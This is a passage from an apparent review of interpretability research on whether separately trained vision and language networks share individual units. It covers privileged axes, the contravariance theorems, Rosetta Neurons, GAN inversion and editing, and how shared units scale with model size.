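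A measure that depends on axes can also separate models that regression can't. Khosla and Williams compared brain activity in three visual pathways with two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a hybrid. Regression ranked the pathways similarly for every model. Soft matching gave higher scores to the convolutional networks than to the transformers, and higher scores to the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, than to the other two. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) likewise finds that an axis-sensitive measure separates the pathways better than overall geometry does.

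In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether some axes are better for the task than others. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective that pushed one layer either towards or away from the same layer of a reference network, with similarity measured by soft matching. For every layer tested, networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But soft matching also depends on the layer's geometry, and pushing a network away from a good geometry would presumably hurt it whatever its axes were. A fairer control would push networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes.

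### From hard tasks to matching axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi try to prove that shared axes are unavoidable under certain conditions. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

The paper calls two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's values before the ReLU into the other's without losing information, and strongly aligned if each unit of one is a rescaled copy of a unit of the other. A unit is "used" if its value before the ReLU is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and it has a non-zero outgoing weight. The measure of difficulty, m, is the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can reach a given loss (the error that training reduces). A task is hard for a layer if m is close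 to d, the number of units in that layer.

The first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every used unit in the earlier layer of the first network has an exact counterpart in the second network. The share of matched units is therefore at least m/d, where m is the number of units the task needs and d is the number in the layer. If a layer has 256 units and the task needs 200 of them, at least 78% must match.

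For example, suppose network A has values z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU, and B has the same values rotated by 45 degrees, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These layers are weakly aligned. Now take a series of inputs for which z₂ stays at 1 and z₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5. In A, the ReLU holds the first unit at zero until z₁ becomes positive, so the next layer's values stay constant for the first half of the series and then change. In B, u₁ is positive and u₂ is negative throughout, so the next layer's values change steadily from the start. No affine map that preserves information can turn one pattern into the other, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer unless B's units switch on at the same points as A's.

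Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It lowers the guaranteed share m/d by an amount that grows with the square of the errors at the two layers. As those errors shrink to zero, all the units the task requires eventually match to any chosen accuracy.

These theorems assume weak alignment at two layers in a row. A further theorem derives it by working backward from the end of the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, that layer's values can be written as a weighted sum of ReLU units in two ways, once for each network. If neither sum contains redundant units, the two sums almost always have the same units, so the layer before is strongly aligned. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The exceptions, in which different units add up to the same function,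 make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

The name comes from an earlier observation in networks similar to AlexNet. When trained from different seeds, these networks are nearly weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, less aligned after it, and nearly weakly aligned again before the next one.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

The theorems require a "minimal" network, meaning one with no redundant units in a layer. Networks in practice have far more weights than they need, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that this doesn't rule them out, because m should be compared with the width of a layer and not with the total number of weights. A layer of a few hundred units is narrow for a task as broad as ImageNet, and larger models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra units. Yamins and Nayebi don't estimate m for any network, which they say would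 require pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

The guarantee is weak for very wide networks. At a fixed loss, m can't rise as a layer gets wider, because the new units could go unused. Brown's widest networks are 32 times as wide as a standard ResNet20, so the theorem can guarantee matches for no more than about 3% of the units in those networks at the loss a standard ResNet20 reaches. A wide network may reach a lower loss that needs more units, but how many more is unknown.

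The approximate version of zippering has a similar problem. Each step back through the network multiplies the error by a constant that depends on the architecture, and Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these constants. If each were 2, going back five layers would multiply the squared error by 1,024, making the guarantee too weak to be useful. They also leave open whether training tends to find the exceptional weights for which zippering fails.

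In Kapoor's training results, most of the geometric agreement between networks is present after one epoch. If networks converge because a hard task has few solutions, the agreement should instead develop as they approach a solution. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern networks that have solved the task, but it suggests that something else produces much of the observed agreement. The theorems are best read as showing how shared geometry can lead to shared units. They don't yet predict how many units two particular networks will share.

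### Where to look in a vision transformer

Kapoor and colleagues also ran the rotation test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and found no privileged axes. Rotating one network left the matching score about the same in every layer. They suggest this is because transformers often have no nonlinearity in the final layers and use GELU, which is smoother than ReLU and can output small negative values.

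Yamins and Nayebi have a more convincing explanation. GELU also acts on each coordinate separately, so it should make some axes privileged, but only where the network applies it. Kapoor's group recorded the class token, a list of numbers that collects information about the whole image. The class token is part of the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer block adds its output, and no coordinate-wise nonlinearity acts on that total. If this explanation is right, there should be privileged axes inside the blocks, among the hidden units of the MLPs. Applying the rotation test to those units would help decide between the two explanations.

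The residual stream may also have weakly preferred axes. De Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent preference there in all twelve of their language models, which the theory doesn't predict. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinates differently from combinations of them.

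## Mining units shared by classifiers and image generators

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues matched channels of convolutional classifiers and image generators, as well as hidden units of transformer MLPs. They recorded each unit's value after its ReLU or GELU because they found these values tend to give distinct activation maps. They did not run a rotation test, so their matches can't show whether those units form privileged axes.

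They used eight types of model, one of them trained separately on two sets of images:

| Model | What it learned to do | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | predict category labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | give matching outputs for altered views of one photograph | ImageNet |
| DINO-ViT | the same, with a transformer | ImageNet |
| MAE | fill in hidden parts of a photograph | ImageNet |
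| CLIP-ResNet50 | match photographs with their captions | WebImageText |
| BigGAN | generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | generate images | LSUN cats, LSUN horses |
| StyleGAN-XL | generate images | ImageNet |

The three generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. It trains alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs.

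StyleGAN-XL is less independent of image classifiers than it appears in the table. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, passed pictures through two pretrained classifiers, an EfficientNet and a transformer called DeiT, and gave the discriminator the resulting features instead of the pictures themselves. They also penalised the generator when another DeiT classifier failed to recognise the intended category. Adding the DeiT features to the EfficientNet ones reduced FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, from 19.51 to 12.43. StyleGAN-XL shares no weights with the five recognition models, but some of its units may resemble theirs because its training used classifiers. Matches with StyleGAN2, which learned without a pretrained classifier or category labels, are better evidence that the same units arise independently.

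### Giving both networks the same picture

Correlating two units requires recording their responses to the same images, but a GAN doesn't take images as input. Dravid and colleagues therefore used images that the generator produced. For each of 1,600 images, they drew a random latent code, recorded the generator's activation maps while it produced the image, and then ran the image through a recognition model.

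This doesn't work for two GANs, because there is no straightforward way to make both generate the same picture. One could search for the code that brings the second GAN's output closest to the first one's picture, but such copies can be rough, as the inversion results below show. All the direct matches in the 2023 study are therefore between a generator and a recognition model.

The method also failed on diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. Dravid and colleagues speculate that the partly finished picture entering each step determines the result more than any single unit does, so the units refine the picture instead of generating its contents. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a later study by some of the same researchers, found matches using diffusion transformers that produce a picture in one step.

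### From correlations to concepts

The matching procedure has five steps.

1. For each pair of units, enlarge the smaller activation map to the size of the larger one by interpolating between neighbouring values.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation of the two units over all positions in all 1,600 pictures. Do this for every unit in every layer of the generator and every unit in every layer of the recognition model.
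3. Keep the pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours with K = 5, so that each unit is among the five most similar to the other.
4. Repeat this for each recognition model and keep the generator units that have a partner in every one of them.
5. Group generator units that are mutual nearest neighbours of one another, and count each group as one concept.

The nearest neighbours in step 2 have to be the most correlated units, because Dravid and colleagues define Rosetta neurons as positively correlated units. The paper calls the correlation a "distance" and defines the nearest neighbours as the units that minimise it, which taken literally would select the most negatively correlated units.

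Comparing all layers avoids a limitation of the 2015 study, which could only match units in the same layer. In *Rosetta Neurons*, the matched units for the colour red are in layer 9 of StyleGAN2, the first block of DINO-ViT and the second block of MAE. For the other three concepts illustrated, the StyleGAN2 units are in layers 5 and 6, and the transformer units are in blocks 7 to 12. Red is therefore the furthest of the four from the generator's input and the nearest to the transformers' input. This makes sense because a recognition model can detect colour directly from the pixels, and a generator can set it late. Four concepts are too few to establish a general rule.

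The resizing in step 1 makes the measure favour pairs of units that respond at a similar level of detail. A map enlarged from 7 by 7 to 56 by 56 is still blurred, so it can't correlate perfectly with a map full of fine edges.

Step 4 joins units from different recognition models without comparing them to each other. If StyleGAN2 unit 12 matches unit 7 in ResNet50 and unit 40 in DINO-ViT, the procedure lists all three as one Rosetta neuron, even if units 7 and 40 are not mutual nearest neighbours. Ignoring the resizing, units 7 and 40 must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more if each correlates with the generator unit at 0.8, but their correlation can be negative if each correlates with the generator unit at only 0.6.

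Each list starts from one generator, so a Rosetta neuron can span at most six models (that generator and the five recognition models). The study covers eight types of model, but it doesn't show that any single unit recurs in all eight.

Setting K = 5 easily produces duplicates. One generator unit can have up to five partners in each of five recognition models, which allows up to 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. Several generator units may also respond to the same thing, such as edges or faces. The grouping in step 5 merges these duplicates, typically into around 50 concepts. Each concept is a group of similar units, so the number of matched units is larger.

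Because the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule sets no minimum correlation, it can produce many matches by chance. Suppose the correlations between 1,000 units in one network and 1,000 in another were independent random numbers. With K = 1, a pair qualifies if its correlation is the largest of the 1,999 entries in its row and column of the correlation matrix. This happens with probability 1/1,999, so about 500 of the million pairs would qualify by chance.

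This shows why the method needs a control, which the 2026 follow-up supplies by matching untrained networks. It is not an estimate of the chance level for Rosetta neurons, because correlations between real units aren't independent and requiring a partner in five models removes many chance matches. The main evidence in the 2023 paper is visual. For each concept, Dravid and colleagues show the activation maps of the matched units side by side, and the units respond in similar places.

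### One dictionary per class

Dravid and colleagues call the resulting list of concepts a dictionary. It lists matched units, unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which is a set of directions. The team builds a separate dictionary for each ImageNet class or single-subject dataset. Their examples include tench (a fish), briard (a long-haired sheepdog), churches, espresso, and the LSUN cats and horses.

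The tench dictionary has concepts for a fish, but also for a person's head, hand and shirt, probably because many photographs of tench show an angler holding one. Others are for contours, shading and skin tone. Network dissection, an earlier method that looks for units whose activation maps agree with labelled regions of an image, would not have found a concept missing from its labels. Matching can find such a concept because it compares units with those of a second network instead of with labels.

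Using pictures from only one class limits what can be inferred from a match. Without sheep in the set, for example, a briard unit and a unit for any shaggy animal would match almost perfectly. The correlations mostly reflect differences between briard pictures and between parts of the same picture, so they are well suited to finding units for body parts, colours and outlines. They provide little evidence about whether two units distinguish briards from other things in the same way.

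Two networks may therefore share more or fewer than 50 units in total. Multiplying 50 by ImageNet's thousand classes could count some units more than once, since a unit for contours or the colour red could appear in many dictionaries. Finding the total would require mining a mixed set of pictures or counting the overlap between the dictionaries.

There is also a risk of mining spurious correlations, since features such as tongues usually appear in a particular context. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a briard concept that appears to represent the dog's tongue. In one example the tongue isn't visible, but the matched units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 both fire where it would normally be.

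The example casts more doubt on the name "tongue" than on the match. Both units respond to the same place in the same unusual picture, so they may share a feature such as the lower part of a dog's muzzle. If one unit detected tongues and the other detected muzzles, the match would be false, and the two would respond differently to pictures of dogs with their mouths closed.

### Inverting an image through matched units

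Matched units can also carry information from a recognition model to a generator for GAN inversion, the task of finding a latent code from which the generator will reproduce a given picture. The usual approach starts from an initial code, compares the generated picture with the target, and adjusts the code step by step to reduce the difference.

Dravid and colleagues compare activation maps instead. They run the target picture I through a recognition model, record the maps of its matched units, and look for a code z that gives their partners in the generator similar maps. The measure of agreement is

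L_act(z, I) = average over matched pairs (j, k) of Σₓ (Gʲₓ − μⱼ)(Dᵏₓ − νₖ) / (σⱼ τₖ).

Here Gʲₓ is the value of generator unit j at position x when the generator runs on code z, and Dᵏₓ is the value of recognition unit k at the same position when the recognition model runs on I. The averages μⱼ and νₖ and the standard deviations σⱼ and τₖ come from the mining stage. The search then minimises

−L_act(z, I) + α L_reg(z),

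where L_reg penalises codes with large entries and α sets the strength of the penalty. The generator's weights stay fixed.

The averages are taken over the whole set of mined pictures, so the score depends on whether a feature is present as well as where it is. Suppose a recognition unit for noses fires on the left of the target picture, and the matching generator unit fires on the right of the generated picture. Moving the generated nose to the left raises the score. If the target has no nose, the recognition unit is below its average everywhere, and the score rises when the generator unit also falls below its own average as the nose disappears. A correlation computed separately within each picture would miss the absence of a nose, because it compares each position only with the rest of the same picture.

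This objective does not compare pixels, so the target can be a picture that the generator could not reproduce. Dravid and colleagues used photographs of dogs as targets for a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats, and obtained cats in the dogs' poses. The matched units include some for noses, ears and contours. They were mined using generated cats, so the transfer works only if the recognition model's units respond to dogs' noses and ears in much the same way as to cats'. The method also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with a similar layout. Dravid and colleagues present these results as illustrations and give no score for how often the transfer succeeds.

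The quantitative test uses 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, five from each class, and StyleGAN-XL as the generator. The baseline minimises only a perceptual loss, which compares the generated picture with the target using a trained network's features. The other versions subtract L_act from this loss, so the optimisation also favours agreement between matched units.

| Objective | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
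|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| with DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| with CLIP-ResNet50 matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| with matches from all five models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a trained network. The rise in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 means roughly 28% less squared error. The copies are still rough, because the typical error at a pixel only falls from about 20% of the full brightness range to about 17%.

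Matching with CLIP alone gives about 85% of the PSNR improvement and the best LPIPS. Using all five models raises PSNR and SSIM slightly further but makes LPIPS worse than with either model alone. The table therefore provides little evidence that being shared by more models makes a unit more useful for inversion.

These results are also much less accurate than the best available inversion. Sauer and colleagues reported a PSNR of 13.5 for StyleGAN-XL with a basic search, at a higher resolution, compared with 10.8 for BigGAN. They then reproduced pictures almost exactly with pivotal tuning, which adjusts the generator's weights around the code already found. Dravid's group did not change the weights, which makes theirs a fairer test of what the existing units can do.

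The improvement supports the matches, because pairs mined only from generated pictures would be unlikely to help reconstruct real photographs if most of the pairs were accidental. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the added term helps because it acts directly on the generator's early layers and constrains the layout, which keeps the search away from poor solutions.

But other information from the recognition model might have produced the same gain. For example, a regression could predict the generator's maps from all of DINO's units, and those predictions could guide the search instead of the matched units. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from information the two networks share, not from a correspondence between single units. The table doesn't include this comparison, or one with randomly chosen pairs of units, so it is better evidence for shared information than for shared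 units.

### Editing pictures

Dravid and colleagues edit a generated picture by changing the activation maps of the generator's Rosetta neurons and then searching for a latent code that produces the changed maps. Doubling the size of every map and cropping it to its center zooms in on the subject. Moving the maps sideways moves the subject, and joining halves of two shifted copies makes it appear twice. The search takes 500 steps, and each edit takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

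They can also change a single concept. After picking one or two relevant units by hand, they set those units' maps to their lowest value and search again. In the examples, this empties a beer glass, takes food off a plate and reduces the water in a fountain. Raising the values adds crema to an espresso or a tongue to a dog.

The edits show that these units can be used to guide changes to the generator's images, but they don't show that the units cause the beer or the tongue to appear. The search changes the latent code, which affects every unit in the network. If a unit tends to be active when there is beer but has no influence on it, codes that keep the unit's activation low will still mostly produce pictures without beer, so the edit will succeed anyway.

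In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested causes more directly by changing the units and measuring whether objects in the output changed. Dravid's group avoided this because they found that direct changes left artefacts in the pictures from large, diverse GANs. Their choice is sensible for editing, but it gives up the evidence about causes that direct changes provide.

The edits also test the match less than inversion does, because the recognition model only determines which units to edit. The target maps are altered versions of the generator's own maps, whereas in inversion the recognition model supplies them too.

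The same approach can help identify what a unit responds to. Dravid and colleagues ran the search with one matched pair at a time, starting from several random codes, and looked at what the resulting pictures had in common. For a unit that fired on a red hat, the pictures suggested that it was responding to the colour rather than the hat. Here too the pictures come from one generator, which may never produce the object that would prove an interpretation wrong.

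### Training a network to translate instead

One can also connect a recognition model to a generator without matching any units. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, kept two finished models fixed and trained a third network, τ, to translate between them:

z_B = τ(v | z_A).

Here z_A is the first model's representation of its input, z_B is a matching representation in the second model, and v is a residual that holds the information in z_B that z_A doesn't determine. For example, the caption "a blue bird" doesn't specify the branch or the background, so many pictures fit it. The network τ is invertible for any given z_A, so v can be recovered exactly from z_B. Training makes v follow a normal distribution that doesn't depend on z_A, so that v contains no information already in z_A. Sampling different values of v then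 gives different pictures for the same caption.

In their best-known example, Rombach and colleagues connected BERT, a language model, to BigGAN. They generated pictures with BigGAN, captioned them with another model, and trained τ on the resulting pairs of sentence representations and latent codes. The combined system generated pictures from text with an FID of 30.63, slightly better than the 32.64 of DM-GAN, which was designed for text-to-image generation. Training took at most a day on one GPU.

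The residual also shows what information a model has discarded. Rombach's group translated successive layers of a segmentation model, which labels each region of a picture. For a given scene, the pictures generated from deeper layers varied more, for instance in colour and lighting, evidently because those layers had lost that information. When an ordinary network replaced τ, it produced only a blurred average for the deepest layer, because it could not represent several possible answers.

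A successful translation shows that one representation contains information about another, but the two may have no units in common. The translator can combine all the entries of z_A in complicated ways, and it could learn to do so equally well after a rotation had mixed them. The claim that two units are Rosetta neurons is much more specific, and anyone can check it by comparing their activation maps position by position. But the method finds only the shared features that a single unit expresses in each network.

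## How the number of shared units changes with model size

*Rosetta Neurons* used only one size of each type of model, so it couldn't show whether larger models share more units than smaller ones. Dravid, Bahri, Efros and Gandelsman (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that the number of shared units grows with model size, but more slowly than the total number of units, so the fraction of units that are shared falls.

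### Twenty-one combinations of vision models

The generators are one-step diffusion transformers from the pixel MeanFlow, Sana and Flux.2 families. The recognition models are DINOv2, OpenCLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and Pixio (trained by predicting pixels). They range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

For each comparison, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues chose models of similar size and recorded the activations of the hidden units in their MLP layers while the generator produced 50,000 pictures and the recognition model processed them. They dropped the class token, which has no position in the picture, and resized the activation maps as in the 2023 study. They then kept only pairs of units that were each other's nearest neighbour by correlation (K = 1, stricter than the K = 5 used in 2023).

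There are 21 combinations of vision models. Thirteen pair a generator with one recognition model, and the other eight include a second recognition model to find units that all three models share. The combinations form five series of increasing model size. Two series have three sizes each, and three have five.

### A falling share

Within a series, the number of shared units R roughly follows a power law,

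R = aN^α,

where N is the number of units, a is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.5 to 0.7. An exponent of 1 would mean that a fixed percentage of units is shared at every size. At 0.6, ten times as many units gives 10^0.6, or about four times, as many shared ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. If a model with 40,000 units shared 4,000 of them, one with 400,000 would share about 16,000, and the percentage would drop from 10% to 4%. Over the same tenfold increase, an exponent of 0.5 gives about three times as many shared units and 0.7 gives five times as many.

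The fits have an R² of around 0.99, but this is easy to reach with three to five points. Suppose three models are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the exponent is 0.7 between the first two and 0.5 between the last two. A straight line through them still has an R² of 0.99, although growth is clearly slowing. The data are therefore much better evidence for sublinear growth than for a constant exponent, and they provide little evidence about models beyond 5 billion parameters.

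In the series with OpenCLIP, the generator family changes as well as the size. The three smallest generators are pixel MeanFlow models, the fourth is Sana and the fifth is Flux.2. The series that pairs generators with DINOv2 alone uses one generator family but has only three sizes.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, doesn't fit the pattern because its number of shared units does not rise steadily with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues suspect that its training method is the cause, since it pushes the model's intermediate representations to keep some of the statistics they had earlier in training. If they are right, the power law depends on how a model is trained and doesn't follow from size alone.

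### Controls

In the earlier example with independent random correlations, about half of all units matched by chance, so the number of such matches would grow in proportion to N. To test for chance matches with real activations, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues shuffled the positions of one model's activations, so that they compared each image patch with an unrelated one. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, from networks with tens of thousands of units or more, and the number no longer followed a power law. There are probably so few chance matches because many units within a network are correlated with one another, so they tend to have the same few best partners.

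They also matched untrained networks of different sizes, and conclude that neither the architecture, nor the random starting weights, nor the larger number of candidate units in a bigger network explains the trend. This control is more demanding in one respect, because untrained networks still receive the same images and their units can respond similarly to brightness or contrast.

Raising K in the series with OpenCLIP produced more pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1. The choice of pictures mattered somewhat more. Matching OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on generated pictures instead of photographs produced 93% as many pairs, including about 86% of the pairs found with photographs. Between one generator and OpenCLIP, the set of matches had nearly stopped changing by 50,000 pictures. Both checks used models at the small end of the range, so they don't establish that 50,000 pictures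 are enough for the largest models.

The shared units are spread over many layers. Some models have more of them near the input, but no single pattern across layers holds at every model size.

The number of shared units also grows sublinearly with model size in language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, which range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. In larger models, the shared units favour narrower sets of words and respond more to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One shared unit in Pythia-6.9B almost perfectly separated JavaScript functions from the rest of a collection in six programming languages.

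### A model of limited capacity

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues explain the slow growth with a mathematical model in which a network divides limited capacity among too many features. They rank the features by importance and assume that importance falls as a power of rank r:

w_r = C r^(−β), with β > 1.

Each feature also has an isolation score s_r, which is the variance the feature contributes to the unit where it stands out most, divided by that unit's variance from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three-quarters of the unit's variance. If the score is 0, no unit isolates the feature, although the network may still represent it in superposition.

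The network then maximises

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm comes from information theory. If a unit's value is a normally distributed feature plus normally distributed noise, and the ratio of their variances is s_r, then reading the unit removes ½ log(1 + s_r) of the uncertainty about the feature. Cleaning up a badly mixed unit is therefore worth more than making a clean one slightly cleaner. The linear limit on total isolation follows if the average variance per unit is bounded and the noise has a fixed minimum.

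The solution takes four steps.

1. A little extra isolation for feature r is worth w_r/(1 + s_r). At the optimum, this value is the same for every feature that gets any isolation, since otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. Call the common value λ, so that 1 + s_r = C r^(−β)/λ.
2. The score falls with rank and reaches zero at a cut-off rank r₀. Setting it to zero there gives λ = C r₀^(−β), and therefore s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to the cut-off.
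3. The sum of these scores is roughly proportional to r₀^β. It has to equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β).
4. A feature gives rise to a shared unit if its score is at least some threshold τ, which is greater than 1. This holds up to rank r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of shared units also grows as N^(1/β).

If β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, a cut-off of 100 requires about 16,250 units and gives 50 shared ones. A cut-off of 1,000 requires about 1.64 million units and gives 500 shared ones. Multiplying the number of units by about 100 therefore multiplies the number of shared units by 10, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

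The shared units also become cleaner as networks grow. The 50th feature has a score of 3 in the smaller network and 399 in the larger one. The features that don't qualify become less isolated on average. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues call this separation the "Neuron Polarization Effect".

### How much the model assumes

Much of this result depends on the model's assumptions. These are that feature importance follows a power law, that even large networks have more features than units, that separately trained networks rank the features alike but mix the less important ones in unrelated ways, and that training finds the best allocation. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2, but β is assumed rather than measured, so some value of β would fit any exponent below 1.

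Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested the mathematics on synthetic activations with 1,024 to 131,072 units. Matching the units recovered exponents within about 0.05 of 1/β. But the researchers had built the predicted isolation scores into the synthetic units, so the simulation tests the matching procedure, not whether real networks divide their capacity this way.

Sublinear growth also requires that units can become arbitrarily clean. In the example with 16,250 units, the most important feature has a score of 9,999, which uses more than 60% of the total. Because the noise has a fixed minimum, a single unit would need more than half of all the variance that the model allows the network. If no score could exceed 99, a cut-off of r₀ would use about 18r₀ of the limit instead of an amount that grows as r₀², so the number of shared units would grow in proportion to N. The explanation therefore works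 only if larger networks keep devoting most of their capacity to units that are already very clean, which real networks seem unlikely to do without limit.

### Judging whether a unit responds to one feature

To test for polarisation, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a model that accepts pictures and text, as a judge. For each size of OpenCLIP, they drew five samples of 100 shared units and five of 100 other units. For each unit, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures with the highest average activation, along with the unit's activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained why the unit fired in all 20 pictures.

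The proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared units and fell for other units. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the diffusion transformers. The team also varied the number of pictures from 2 to 50. More pictures led to fewer "yes" answers in both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed stable.

The judge, GPT-5.4, was tested for reliability in five runs of 100 units drawn at random from a small OpenCLIP model. After seeing a unit's top 20 pictures, it had to decide which of ten new pictures also excited the unit, without seeing their activation maps. Five were the unit's next most exciting pictures and five came from the bottom half of its activations. GPT-5.4 classified 79.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified only 69.8% of the pictures that excited the unit, but 86.5% of those it picked were correct.

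The judge can therefore usually tell what a unit responds to, but the test doesn't check its verdict on whether that is one feature or several. For example, GPT-5.4 could describe a unit as responding to cat faces and car fronts, sort the new pictures perfectly, and still wrongly count these as one feature. The verdict also depends on how broadly one defines a feature. In the paper's example, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature, and two if each species does. This ambiguity affects the percentages more than the comparisons between groups, provided the judge applies the same standard at every size.

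An earlier experiment with human judges found no benefit from size. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine models on more than 1,900 people. Participants saw pictures that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it more. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Scores dropped sharply when the new pictures were less extreme, a difficulty that GPT-5.4 did not face.

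The two results are compatible, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random and most units are not shared. For example, as models grow, shared units could fall from 10% to 4% of all units, while the proportion with a single feature rises from 60% to 80% among shared units and falls from 30% to 25% among the rest. The overall proportion with a single feature would then drop from 33% to 27%, even though the shared units had become clearer. The studies also cover different model sizes. The largest model in the human experiment has 89 million parameters, about the same as the smallest in the 2026 comparison.

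### Whether weak matches count

The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, but the mathematical model implies one, because a score above 1 in both networks corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. The measured and predicted counts therefore refer to the same units only if most mutual nearest neighbours are well correlated.

Weak matches are more likely to be pairs that share only a general response, for instance to blank sky, than products of pure chance, since few matches remained after shuffling. The shuffled count doesn't show how many pairs share only a general response. The best score expected by chance also rises little with model size. Gröger and colleagues show that the best of M chance scores exceeds the average by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of log M, so going from 40,000 candidates to 400,000 raises the limit on that excess by only about 10%.

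With K = 1, the rule can also discard strong matches. In the earlier three-unit table, it dropped A2 despite a correlation of 0.8 with B1, because the similar unit A1 had a slightly higher correlation with B1. If larger models have more of these near-duplicates, the share of matched units will fall even if the share with a close counterpart stays the same. Raising K should recover some of the lost matches, but a fixed K may miss more of them if the number of duplicates grows with model size.

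*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) shows how a correlation threshold can affect results in language models. The researchers compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each unit in one model, they found the highest correlation with any unit in another, then subtracted the highest correlation after an approximate random rotation of each layer. As in the rotation test on vision models, this subtraction discounts agreement that doesn't depend on the unit axes, including much of the agreement that comes from general responses. They averaged this "excess correlation" over the other four models and counted the units whose average was above 0.5.

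Only 1,253 of GPT2-medium's 98,304 units (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with about 1,530 of GPT2-small's 36,864 (4.16%). The larger model therefore had fewer shared units in total as well as a smaller percentage. But Pythia-160M, which has as many units as GPT2-small, had only about 460 shared units (1.26%). That is nearly the same percentage as in GPT2-medium, so between these two models the number of shared units rises in proportion to size. Gurnee and colleagues leave the effect of size open and write that no principled threshold exists. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), keeps the threshold at 0.5 and repeats the analysis at 0.4 and 0.6.

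The same check on the vision models would also test the mathematical model, which predicts that a stricter correlation threshold lowers the number of shared units without changing the exponent. With an exponent of 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should remove about a third of the shared units at every model size.

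## How mixed units hide shared features

A unit can fall below a correlation threshold even if the other network has every feature it responds to. For example, let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be independent features, each with variance 1. One network has the unit (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and another has the unit (f₁ + f₃)/√2. The units share only f₁, which contributes half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5. Both networks contain f₁, but neither has a unit that isolates it.

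### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer in network A has the units a₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and a₂ = (f₂ + f₃)/√2, and a layer in network B has b₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and b₂ = (f₁ + f₃)/√2. The units a₁ and b₁ match perfectly, but a₂ and b₂ correlate at only 0.5, so one-to-one matching gives an average correlation of 0.75. Regression can't fully recover b₂ either, because a₁ and a₂ together explain only a third of its variance. Each layer has only two units for three features, and the two layers span different planes, unlike the rotated units in the earlier examples.

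All three features are still recoverable if they are never negative and rarely occur together. One only has to look at which units are active:

| Feature present | Active units in A | Active units in B |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a₁ | b₁ and b₂ |
| f₂ | a₁ and a₂ | b₁ |
| f₃ | a₂ | b₂ |

Someone who reads each layer this way gets the same three features from both networks and can match them perfectly. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network to try to do this for thousands of features, without knowing in advance what they are.

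### How superposition lowers matching scores

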